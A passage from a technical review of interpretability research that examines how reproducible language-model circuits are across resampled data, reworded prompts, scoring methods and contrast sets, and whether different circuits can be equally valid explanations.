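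Surprisingly, new datasets gave more stable circuits than resamples of a single dataset. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the bootstrap exposes the noise of a limited sample, while the general mechanism is more robust to shifts in the kind of prompt. But a newly drawn dataset is also a limited sample, so if it has the same size and source, it should have the same noise, plus the effect of any shift.

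A bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and leaves out others, but this repetition alone is unlikely to explain a drop in overlap from 0.79 to 0.56. For a simple average, it should make little difference. The average of a bootstrap sample varies around the original average with a standard error of about σ/√*n*, the same as the standard error of the average of a new sample of *n* prompts around the true mean. So two bootstrap averages should differ about as much as two averages from new samples. Selecting edges is not a simple average, so the overlaps for bootstrap and new samples need not match exactly.

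The circuit errors suggest a different explanation. In every row of the table, the error under the bootstrap is within 0.02 of the error on the original data. Resampling therefore did not make the circuits less faithful, although Méloux and colleagues describe the high bootstrap error as a failure to generalise to small variations in the data. The error changes far more on the new datasets. For indirect object identification in Llama, it falls from 0.65 on the original data to 0.15 on the new data, whereas sampling error with 1,000 prompts would be about 0.015. The new datasets therefore probably contained a different mix of prompts or led to circuits of a different size. This inference from the published figures does not explain everything, because the two errors are similar on greater-than but the overlaps still differ.

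The new datasets may also have been larger, which would make their averages more precise. Méloux and colleagues do not state how many prompts any dataset contained, so it is unclear whether the original and new datasets were the same size. They followed the setup of Hanna and colleagues, who used 1,000 prompts each for indirect object identification and greater-than, but used a different generator for agreement.

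The paraphrase figures need a further adjustment, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, and agreement has the highest errors in the Llama models. On the five combinations of task and model that all three tests share, the averages are:

| Source of the datasets | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.75 | 0.16 |
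| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The error thus appears to halve, from 0.300 for new datasets to 0.150 for paraphrases, almost entirely because of the missing task. The low overlap under the bootstrap, by contrast, becomes even more pronounced. The bootstrap is still the best available estimate of sampling noise for the original datasets, but the difference between 0.561 and 0.790 does not measure the effect of switching resampling methods.

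### Other settings, and what to report

Choices made by the researcher can change a circuit as much as a new sample does. Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of scoring method, averaging rule and replacement activation in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with the data held fixed. On the greater-than task, one combination gave a 10-edge circuit that shared only 3 edges with the 28-edge reference circuit, a Jaccard index of 0.086. The two circuits still had almost the same circuit error (0.20 and 0.19). On indirect object identification, the circuit from a method that averages the gradients at only the original prompt and the contrast input shared one edge with the reference circuit.

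For GPT-2 small, they also replaced the contrast prompts with random noise added to the token embeddings. As they raised the noise strength from 0.01 to 5, the relative spread of the overlaps peaked at about 0.2. Stronger noise tests the model differently, so the circuit need not stay the same, but the peak shows that the circuits found are much less reproducible at some strengths than at others.

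Based on these results, they recommend that a paper presenting a circuit also report the average Jaccard index between bootstrap circuits and the relative spread of the circuit error. They say it should also justify its settings, disclose whether the circuit appears only under some of them, and show what happens as the contrast varies. In their own test with 100 resamples, only the one-edge circuit in the table had a mean bootstrap Jaccard index above 0.69.

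Following this advice takes little compute. A researcher who saves each edge's score on each prompt can compute a bootstrap average by weighting the saved scores, and then only has to repeat the selection, without running the model again. Méloux and colleagues also suggest treating the set of bootstrap circuits as a rough probability distribution over circuits. A reader could then see, for instance, that one edge appeared in 98 of 100 circuits and another in 55, and judge which parts of the diagram to rely on. These frequencies would also reveal any stable core.

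### A more accurate way to score edges

Some of the noise comes from the gradient estimates, and a better estimate might reduce it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose conductance-based edge attribution patching, or CEAP. Like EAP-IG, it moves the input in small steps from the contrast input to the original prompt and computes the gradient at each step. EAP-IG multiplies the average of these gradients by the total change in the edge's activation. CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change that takes place during that step, and then adds up the products:

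CEAP score of *e* = Σₖ (*z*ₖ₊₁ − *z*ₖ) · ∇*M*ₖ

Here *z*ₖ is the activation on the edge at step *k*, and ∇*M*ₖ is the gradient of the output measure at that step. The score runs from contrast to original, so its sign is the opposite of the patching score's, but this doesn't affect rankings by magnitude. CEAP and EAP-IG give the same score if the activation changes by the same amount at every step. They differ when an activation stays constant for most of the steps and then changes quickly.

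A small example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose the input *x* moves from 0 to 1 and the output is the sum of two branches. Branch A has the activation *x* and adds it to the output. Branch B has the activation *x*³ and adds 1.5 times its square.

| | Change in output when patched | EAP-IG score | CEAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Branch B | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

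Branch B has a larger effect than A, but EAP-IG ranks it lower. B's activation barely changes at first, when its gradient is close to zero, and changes mostly near the end, when the gradient is steep. EAP-IG weights the early and final parts equally, which halves B's score.

Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They say that a scoring method preserves additive order if, whenever the output is a sum of separate branches, the branch with the larger patching effect gets the larger score in absolute value. Conductance has this property, but the EAP-IG score does not. Conductance adds up the small changes in a branch's contribution along the path, which gives the total change, and this is exactly what patching that branch measures. The CEAP score approximates this sum with a finite number of steps.

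The theorem covers only outputs that are sums of separate branches. Components of a transformer add their outputs to the residual stream, but later components combine these contributions in more complicated ways. Wu and colleagues argue that any combination looks like a sum when the changes are small enough, but changes from one prompt to another may not be that small. The theorem is also about ranking branches correctly on a single pair of prompts, whereas resampling noise is variation between samples. A score that is wrong in the same way on every sample would still be stable. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether CEAP is more stable.

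Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B on the same three kinds of task. For each task, they started from about 10,000 prompts and drew four subsets of 1,000 without replacement. They searched for a circuit on each subset, at a range of circuit sizes, and computed the Jaccard index for all six pairs. They kept the templates separate because they found that different templates activate different circuits. This design avoids the repeated prompts and unknown dataset sizes that complicate the bootstrap comparison above.

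CEAP circuits overlapped more than EAP-IG circuits, or about as much, and were about as faithful, so the gain in stability did not come from choosing edges that are stable but irrelevant to the task. Wu and colleagues use the word "substantially" for the reduction in their abstract, but they plot overlap against circuit size and give no average gain, so the claim is hard to check against a single number. They also used 200 steps for both methods, while Hanna and colleagues had found 5 sufficient for EAP-IG in practice, and the advantage may differ with so few steps. Even a perfect estimate would leave the variation that Méloux and colleagues found in the exact scores.

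### Keeping only edges with a consistent sign

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, an entry in a competition based on the MIB benchmark, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) keep the EAP-IG scores but change how edges are selected. They compared edge scores across 10 samples, leaving out edges whose mean score was practically zero. On indirect object identification, 9.1 percent of edges in GPT-2 small had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. On multiple-choice questions, the same was true of 6.5 percent of edges in Qwen-2.5, a small open model from Alibaba. An edge whose score changes sign seems to help the model in one sample and hinder it in another, so they regard it as a likely product of noise.

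Their filter draws τ bootstrap samples, usually 10, and computes an edge's average score on each. From the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of these averages, it forms the interval

μ ± 1.96 σ / √τ

and keeps the edge only if the whole interval lies on one side of a threshold.

This test is weaker than it looks. The standard deviation across bootstrap averages already estimates the uncertainty from having a limited number of prompts. Dividing it by √τ measures how precisely τ resamples estimate their own average, and a researcher can make that estimate as precise as desired by resampling the same prompts more often. For an edge with μ = 0.02 and σ = 0.02, a threshold of zero, and τ = 10, the interval runs from about 0.008 to 0.032, so the filter keeps the edge. The usual bootstrap interval, μ ± 1.96σ, runs from −0.019 to 0.059, which includes zero, so the edge's sign is uncertain. With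 enough resamples, the filter would keep almost every edge whose average is not exactly at the threshold.

Nikankin and colleagues evaluated the filter on six combinations of model and task, using two scores from the benchmark. The first score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, which is higher when a method finds edges that help the model. On the validation data, the filter improved this score in all six cases, by 1 to 16 percent. The second score is the distance between that curve and 1, which is lower when a circuit behaves like the full model, including its weaknesses. The filter improved this score in two cases and worsened it in four. For Qwen-2.5 on indirect object identification, the distance rose from 0.025 to 0.285. On the final test data, they combined the filter with an optimiser that chooses all the edges at once, and the first score improved in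 four of the six cases.

The filter improves circuits' task performance more reliably than their resemblance to the model. Nikankin and colleagues did not measure how much the filtered circuits overlap between samples, so their results do not show whether filtering makes circuits more stable. They noticed that the optimiser achieved much higher total edge scores than greedy search without a comparable gain in faithfulness. They suspect that the scores do not match the edges' true importance, a problem that resampling would not fix.

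### Swings in faithfulness from prompt to prompt

A new sample can also change how good a fixed circuit appears to be. Miller and colleagues found that a circuit can be faithful on average while its score varies widely between prompts. Wu and colleagues tested whether this happens because a circuit built from average scores suits some prompts better than others. They found a separate circuit for each prompt, and the variation remained.

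Unfaithfulness here is the distance between faithfulness and 1, so 0 is ideal. In one set of agreement prompts for GPT-2 small, with circuits of about 826 edges, most prompts scored low but one scored about 20. For that prompt, a circuit of 31 edges scored 0.267, and the score rose to about 80 at some larger sizes. Adding edges should bring a circuit closer to the full model, so this increase suggests a problem with the measure.

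The problem lies in the denominator. Faithfulness divides the circuit's response to the cue by the full model's response, and on some prompts the model hardly responds. Consider two prompts on which the circuit misses the model's response by the same amount:

| | Full model's response | Circuit's response | Gap | Faithfulness | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
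| Prompt 2 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 21 | 20 |

Wu and colleagues found this pattern throughout their data. Unfaithfulness was usually highest where the model's response was weakest, while the plain gap between circuit and model tended to grow with the response. They gave each circuit the worst score found at its own size or any larger size to reduce the noise in single-prompt scores, but the same trends generally appeared in the ordinary scores.

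Circuits of equal size also capture a smaller share of the total edge scores on the weak prompts, so division by a small number is not the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues attribute this smaller share to "selective contribution scaling", in which a stronger response to a cue greatly increases the contributions of the most important edges but only slightly increases those of minor edges. When the response is weak, importance is therefore spread more evenly across edges, and a circuit of the same size captures less of it. The correlations behind this account held up well across the templates of all three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

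They consider the swings largely benign. That seems right for extreme scores, because an unfaithfulness of 20 need not mean that the circuit is missing something large. But the circuit is still wrong about Prompt 2, where it responds clearly to a cue that barely affects the model. Using the circuit to explain the model's behavior on that prompt would be misleading.

The choice of average determines how much such prompts affect a reported result. The mean of the two faithfulness scores in the table is 10.9, almost entirely because of Prompt 2. Summing the responses before dividing gives 0.81 / 0.81 = 1, a perfect score only because the circuit's shortfall on one prompt cancels its overshoot on the other. If researchers average the scores, one more weak prompt in a new sample can make an unchanged circuit look much worse. Summing first is steadier but can hide errors that cancel, so the plain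 gap on each prompt is also worth reporting.

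## Rewording the prompts or changing the contrast set

Collecting more prompts reduces the differences between circuits found on samples from the same source, but it cannot remove the differences between circuits for two wordings that the model processes differently.

### Circuits for single prompts

Wu and colleagues looked for such differences by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, to avoid averaging across wordings. They scored edges with CEAP, their modification of EAP-IG, and generally made the circuits large enough to bring the average unfaithfulness below 0.2. For subject–verb agreement, they used 15 sentence templates, each in a singular and a plural version. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, with many edges shared within each group and almost none shared between them. Noise in the single-prompt scores cannot explain this, because it would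 also have lowered the overlap within each group. The circuits also varied with the template in Pythia-160M and in the other two tasks. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, however, even circuits of 6,000 edges did not bring the average unfaithfulness below 0.2.

The agreement patterns are different constructions that test the same rule of grammar, not paraphrases of one another, and they differ in where the cue is. In nine of them, such as "The book from the authors", the contrast input changes a word before the end. The final word is the same in both runs, so the cue can reach the final position only through an attention head. In the other six, such as "The teachers the parent", the contrast input changes the last word, so the cue starts at the final position. The two kinds of pattern therefore need partly different edges, which may account for the two groups.

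Wu and colleagues also took two agreement prompts, one of each kind, and tested each prompt's circuit on the other. The circuits had 712 and 754 edges, and their Jaccard index was 0.126. The scores below are the probability of the correct verb forms minus that of the wrong ones.

| | "The senators like to watch television shows and" | "The teachers the parent" |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
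| The prompt's own circuit | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| The other prompt's circuit | 0.257 | −0.224 |

The "parent" circuit works tolerably well on the "senators" prompt, but the "senators" circuit fails on the "parent" prompt, with a negative score. Wu and colleagues conclude that the borrowed circuit pushes the model in the wrong direction, but the negative score alone does not establish this. Edges outside the circuit keep their values from the contrast input, "The teachers the parents", which favours the wrong verb form by design. A circuit that carried none of the cue would therefore probably score below zero too. The table for this case omits the model's score on the contrast input, which would show whether the circuit has no effect or pushes the model further towards the wrong verb form.

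### One head, two kinds of input

Patching depends on a contrast input, so some of these differences could come from the contrasts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem with ACC++, a method that needs only one ordinary run of the model. To explain why an attention head attends to a particular token, ACC++ splits the head's input into contributions from earlier components, each along a direction taken from the head's own weights. It then removes the largest contributions one by one until the head no longer attends to that token. The removed contributions, called signals, become edges of the circuit, and ACC++ repeats the procedure for the earlier heads that produced them.

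Researchers traced a circuit for each indirect-object prompt that the model answered correctly, using 15 wordings and both orders of the names, and then clustered the circuits by overlap. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order. Prompts that begin "Mary and John" and continue with "John gave" formed one cluster, and prompts that begin "John and Mary" formed the other. Wording made no clear difference within either cluster. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording. A researcher therefore cannot assume that a prompt change with little effect on the circuits in one model will have little effect in another.

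The two clusters in GPT-2 small share many components, including head 9 in layer 9, which copies the right name to the output. But the signals that direct this head's attention differ sharply between the clusters. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name comes first, this signal would pick out the wrong person, and the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A circuit diagram of components alone would hide this difference. Franco and colleagues count two edges as the same only if their directions also match, so the overlaps they report are not comparable with those from ordinary edge circuits.

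The labels are less certain than the clusters. A language model judged how well the labels fitted, and only 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 small had a label that fitted their strongest examples reliably better than it fitted random text.

Franco and colleagues repeated the analysis in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese with mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits clustered first by name order and then by language, so the circuit for an English prompt was more similar to that for a Spanish prompt in the same order than to that for an English prompt in the other order. More closely related languages also had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and genealogical distance. This correlation is suggestive at best because four languages give only six pairs.

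### Testing circuits on other versions of a task

Two circuits can have different edges and still do the same job, so overlap alone cannot show that a model uses two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues ran transfer tests on a much larger scale, writing 32 variants of four tasks: 7 of indirect object identification, 17 of entity binding, 5 of addition and 3 of sequence completion. An entity-binding prompt lists which object is in which box, such as a medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and the model must name the object in one of the boxes. In sequence completion, the model continues a repeated list of names. The variants changed one thing at a time, such as the number of people, the word order or the type of label, but kept the same rule for finding the answer.

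The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each tested only on tasks that it could do reasonably well. For each variant, Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5 percent of edges and measured faithfulness on 200 other prompts. They then compared variants in pairs. When the circuit from variant *i* runs on the test prompts of variant *j*, its shortfall is

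shortfall(*i* → *j*) = *f*(*C*ⱼ, *D*ⱼ) − *f*(*C*ᵢ, *D*ⱼ)

Here *f* is faithfulness, *C* is a variant's circuit and *D* is its test set. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the noise estimated by bootstrapping the test sets.

| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
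| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Less than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. But if each direction is counted separately, 172 of the 272 transfers (63 percent) succeeded. Three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so it dominates the totals. Sequence completion had no failures, so not every change to a prompt brings in a new mechanism.

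Entity binding in Qwen showed the clearest gradual change. The prompts listed eight objects in eight boxes, and the variants differed only in which object the final question asked about. The circuit for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions had Jaccard indices of 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and eighth positions had an index of 0.41. Transfer also weakened with distance. This looks more like one mechanism that shifts gradually along the list than two separate mechanisms.

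One-way transfer is by far the most common result and the hardest to interpret. It can mean that one variant needs everything the other needs and more. In Llama, for example, a circuit from a group of three-number sums also worked on two-number sums, but the circuit from two-number sums did not work on that group. Partly overlapping mechanisms could also produce one-way transfer. The 7 pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms, because neither circuit contains everything the other variant needs.

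The criterion for failure is also fairly easy to meet, since any shortfall larger than the noise counts, even one too small to matter in practice. The noise estimate covers the choice of test prompts but not the choice of the 600 discovery prompts, so even a second circuit found on the same variant might occasionally fail.

Edge overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for circuit pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that failed both ways. An index of 0.54 alone therefore could not show whether two circuits were interchangeable.

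### One circuit for two mechanisms

If different prompts use different mechanisms, a search on a mixed dataset has to do something with both. Rai and colleagues tested this with datasets that were half one task and half another. In Llama, the circuits for two-number addition and entity binding did not work on each other's task, but the circuit from the mixture worked on both:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
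|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Twenty-eight percent of the edges in the mixed circuit were in both single-task circuits, 15 percent were only in the addition circuit, 55 percent were only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 percent were in neither. The search had therefore joined two circuits rather than found a new mechanism common to both tasks. A researcher who did not know that the dataset was mixed would see one faithful circuit and might try to explain it as a single algorithm. The other models and scoring methods gave similar results.

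All three circuits were about the same size, so these percentages mean that the mixed circuit kept only about 43 percent of the addition circuit's edges, yet it was just as faithful on addition. Two circuits that each contain 5 percent of the model's edges (roughly 50,000 in Llama) can differ a great deal without differing in anything the task needs.

When a dataset mixes groups of prompts unequally, the circuit can omit all the edges that matter specifically to a smaller group. In the earlier toy circuit, edge B had little effect on prompts 1 and 2 but a large effect on prompt 3. Suppose prompt 3 represents a real class that makes up 20 percent of the dataset, and the circuit is again limited to two edges.

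| | Common prompts (80%) | Minority prompts (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of A | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Effect of B | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Effect of C | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Share of the total effect in A and C | 89% | 53% | 80% |

The search keeps A and C, although B is the most important edge for one prompt in five. If the effects add up, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.80, which Rai and colleagues say is a commonly accepted level. On the minority prompts, the circuit captures barely half of the behaviour. More data would not correct this, because B enters the circuit only if the minority exceeds 29 percent of the prompts. The circuit would also look very stable. With 1,000 prompts, the gap between the average effects of B and C is more than seven times its standard error, so nearly every new sample would exclude B again.

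Averaging can also hide the effect of an edge that helps with one wording and hinders with another, because the two effects may nearly cancel. Nikankin and colleagues regard edges whose effect changes sign between samples as likely noise, but in a dataset with several kinds of prompt, some of these edges may belong to mechanisms that oppose each other.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) showed that an edge's scores can cancel even within a single prompt. Most automatic methods add up an edge's scores over all token positions, so a score of 100 at one position and −100 at another sum to zero. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, Haklay and colleagues ranked the edges once with signs, so that positions could cancel, and once without. The top 1 percent of edges differed by 17.1 percent between the two rankings, but by only 3.9 percent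 between different subsets of the data ranked by the same rule. In a similar comparison, edges with small effects at many positions displaced edges with a large effect at one. On the greater-than task, scoring each position separately gave circuits that were about as faithful with far fewer edges.

### Why paraphrasing looked fairly harmless

These results seem to conflict with those of Méloux and colleagues, whose circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. Much of the conflict can be explained by which prompts each circuit was computed from. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts from different templates, and Rai and colleagues compared circuits averaged over 600 prompts of one variant. Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole datasets, which usually combine several templates. If every paraphrased dataset contains a similar mixture,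 the averages will be similar even if the model processes the individual prompts very differently. The toy circuit of A and C is stable for the same reason.

The score used by Méloux and colleagues also measures how well circuits from different paraphrased datasets agree with one another, not how well they agree with the circuit from the original wording. The near-zero overlap in GPT-2 small came from subject–verb agreement, the one task they did not paraphrase. On the tasks they did paraphrase, their average scores ranged from 0.64 for greater-than in Llama-3.2-1B to 0.89 for indirect objects in GPT-2 small. Their circuits were also tiny by comparison, and edges that are important for every wording are more likely to make up a large part of a tiny circuit. No study has yet measured single prompts, single templates and mixed datasets with the same model, method and circuit size, so how much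 each difference contributes is unknown.

High overlap between averaged datasets can therefore occur even when each dataset involves several mechanisms. Low overlap between templates, in turn, does not necessarily mean that the mechanisms differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues, who worked with rare and common tokens, attribute it to a single mechanism that appears in different circuits.

### Grouping prompts before the search

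Since the trouble arises when a search averages over unlike prompts, Rai and colleagues propose separating the prompts first. They call this data-driven circuit discovery. In the version they tested, it works as follows:

1. Score every edge on every prompt with EAP-IG.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that holds 99 percent of the total score.
3. Compress these marks to 20 numbers per prompt and sort the prompts into clusters with similar numbers.
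4. Run the usual circuit search on each cluster.

The method separated different tasks without any labels. Given a mixture of indirect-object and sequence prompts in GPT-2 small, it produced seven clusters, each containing prompts from only one task. The circuits from these clusters were faithful on their own task, but their faithfulness was close to zero on almost all prompts from the other. When Rai and colleagues grouped the prompts at random, every circuit worked on both tasks, as the merged circuits had.

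Variants of a single task were harder to separate. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit had transferred, the clusters matched the variants well. All of the indirect-object prompts and 87 to 99 percent of the entity-binding prompts fell into a cluster dominated by one variant. But only four of these pairs gave circuits that clearly covered different variants, compared with two under random grouping. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than chance.

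In the within-task tests, Rai and colleagues also set the number of clusters to the known number of variants, because the automatic rule produced too many. A researcher would not normally know that number. They present the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms, which a researcher must still test by transfer. At present, the method can reveal a sharp division that nobody suspected, but a failure to find clusters is weak evidence that a task has only one mechanism.

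### Sparse models and the prospects for steering

A model might be easier to explain if training forced it to reuse one circuit for every wording. Wu and colleagues tested this on small code-writing models that Leo Gao and colleagues had trained with most weights fixed at zero. Earlier work had found that such sparse models have smaller task circuits. The two tasks were to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it and to continue correctly after the Python keywords "else" and "elif". Each circuit contained about 5.2 percent of the edges.

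Sparse training did not merge the circuits. On the quotation task, circuits from different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.37 in an ordinary model and 0.31 in the sparse model closest to it in overall performance. On the other task, the index was 0.39 in both models. As the number of nonzero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million across the sparse models, overlap between templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34 on the quotation task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on the other. But overlap between the circuits for the two tasks rose about as much as overlap between the quotation templates, possibly because a model with fewer usable weights has to use the same components for more tasks. Even in the ordinary models, overlap between templates was far from zero, so the sharp split seen in GPT-2 small is not typical of every model and task.

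Wu and colleagues are pessimistic about steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by intervening on its internal parts. They argue that people can phrase a task in endlessly many ways, so no researcher can find the circuits for all of them, and an intervention that works on the tested wordings may fail on others. The warning is reasonable, but the number of circuits could be limited even if the number of templates is not. Their own 30 sentence versions produced only two main groups in GPT-2 small, and a modest set of circuits might cover most of what users write. Their direct evidence of a failed intervention is the single pair of prompts described above. They also suggest that researchers can be more confident in an intervention the more the circuits for different templates agree, a practical check that does not depend on the pessimistic conclusion.

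### Changing only the contrast set

Steering experiments can also test the effect of changing only the contrast set while keeping the original prompts the same. The model processes those prompts exactly as before, so any change in the explanation comes from the new comparison and not from a different mechanism for the original prompts.

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, build circuits from SAE features. An edge links a feature in one layer to a feature in the next layer that has an SAE, provided that both are active on the same prompt and their directions are roughly aligned. The contrast is a separate set of prompts without the target behaviour, not a matched partner for each prompt. Each edge gets the score

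specificity = share of target prompts with the edge − share of contrast prompts with the edge

The circuit consists of the 30 highest-scoring edges. For each layer, the method averages the directions of the features in these edges. Adding a multiple of this average to the residual stream steers the model.

In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers compared results from their usual contrast set with results from four alternatives. The first three replaced only the contrast set, while the last reshuffled both sets of prompts. The researchers measured the effect as the fall in the probability of toxic text or of the answer that flatters the user.

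| Contrast set | Toxicity: edge overlap | Toxicity: cosine of steering directions | Toxicity: effect | Sycophancy: edge overlap | Sycophancy: cosine of steering directions | Sycophancy: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.167 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| New sample, same domain | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.170 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.000 |
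| General web text | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.118 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.000 |
| Both sets reshuffled | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.175 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.073 |

For toxicity, using general web text as the contrast set replaced nearly all of the circuit's edges, but the steering directions stayed fairly similar and steering still worked. Averaging explains part of this, since different edges can involve features that point in similar directions. The change of circuit hardly matters for reducing toxic output, but an overlap of 0.07 means that the features identified as producing toxic text depend almost entirely on the choice of harmless text.

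On sycophancy, the method failed completely with both kinds of unrelated text. Saadatinia and colleagues explain that this happened because the sycophancy prompts are multiple-choice questions and the unrelated texts are not. An edge that responds to answer options appears on nearly every sycophancy prompt. It scores close to 0 when the contrast set is other multiple-choice questions, but close to 1 when the contrast set is Wikipedia text, and it can then displace the edges that concern sycophancy.

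The difference in format cannot be the whole explanation, however, because a new contrast sample from the same domain also cut the effect from 0.070 to 0.014, even though reshuffling both sets left it intact. In the sycophancy results, directions with no effect still had a cosine of about 0.34 with the original, which suggests that the 0.60 for toxicity is weaker evidence of similarity than it would be if unrelated directions scored near zero.

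## Whether different circuits are different explanations

Two circuits can contain the same edges, carry out the same computation, or support the same statement about the model, such as that it picks out the right name in its late layers. Overlap scores measure only shared edges. Circuits with the same edges can still compute different things. For example, one head in GPT-2 small follows different signals depending on which name comes first. If two heads do the same job, two circuits can compute the same thing through different edges. A vague enough statement can be true of two circuits that compute different things.

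Hanna and colleagues argued in 2024 that researchers comparing circuits found by different methods should compare their faithfulness as well as their overlap. But several circuits can be perfectly faithful, so faithfulness cannot always distinguish between them.

### Several perfect circuits in one network

In a network with only a few neurons, researchers can list every circuit and check whether exactly one passes the standard tests. Méloux, Maniu, Portet and Peyrard did this in 2025, using small perceptrons trained on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. They tried both of the usual ways to explain a network: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and proposing an algorithm and then locating it in the network. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, neither approach gave a unique explanation. Many circuits reproduced the network without error, one circuit could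 have several interpretations, and several algorithms passed the causal tests for the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size.

A made-up network shows how this can happen. It computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has four hidden neurons, A, B, C and D, and outputs 1 if A − B + C + D is above 0.5.

| Inputs | A: at least one | B: both | C: only the first | D: only the second | A − B | C + D | Whole network |
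|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two circuits, one made of A and B and the other of C and D, each give the right answer on every input. They are the same size and share no edges, but they suggest different algorithms. With A and B, the network checks that at least one input is on and then rules out the case where both are, while with C and D it checks for each acceptable case separately. Collecting more data would not help to choose between them, because the table already contains every possible input.

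Removing A and B from the whole network changes none of its answers, and neither does removing C and D. The network therefore uses both methods, and each circuit is an accurate but incomplete account of it. The two circuits contradict each other only if a researcher presents one as the complete explanation of the network.

In a language model, too, more prompts reduce sampling error but cannot distinguish between two exactly equivalent edges. If the circuit can include only one of them and it is chosen at random, two samples will produce different circuits half the time, regardless of how many prompts they contain.

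A follow-up study, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026), found that widening the hidden layers of small perceptrons led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly related to uniqueness. Simpler tasks reduced the networks to one causal pathway but increased the number of redundant circuits. If these results carry over to language models, which are far wider, simple test tasks such as copying should have a great many equivalent circuits.

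### Comparing algorithms without naming them

If one network can have several valid descriptions, comparing descriptions is a risky way to decide whether two explanations agree. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that needs no description. Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To compare two models, the test does the following:

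1. It makes a variant of one model by altering parts outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the model's algorithm unchanged.
2. It checks whether the variant's internal activations are closer to those of the original or to those of the other model. Closeness means how well a linear transformation turns one set of activations into the other.
3. It repeats this many times, making variants of both models.

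If the models share an algorithm, a variant should be closer to its own original only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If variants are always closer to their own original, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried the test on networks built to follow known algorithms. The task was to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four algorithms sorted the numbers and two counted them, with 100 networks for each algorithm. Sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average against one another but 0.01 against the counting algorithms, so the score reflects degrees of similarity. On indirect object identification, models averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This matches earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

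The test cannot yet settle disputes about unstable circuits, because making a variant requires knowing which parts of the model lie outside the circuit. For indirect object identification, Sun and Toneva took this information from published circuits. Two circuits that include different parts would give different variants, and perhaps different scores.

### Copying rare and common tokens

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for equivalent circuits in real language models. Each prompt is a meaningless sequence of five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, and the centres of the bands range from about 2 to 100 occurrences per million tokens of the Pile. A fifth condition, the control, draws from all four bands in proportion to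 natural frequency. The bands have the same mix of word lengths. The contrast input replaces the repeated words with random ones from the same band.

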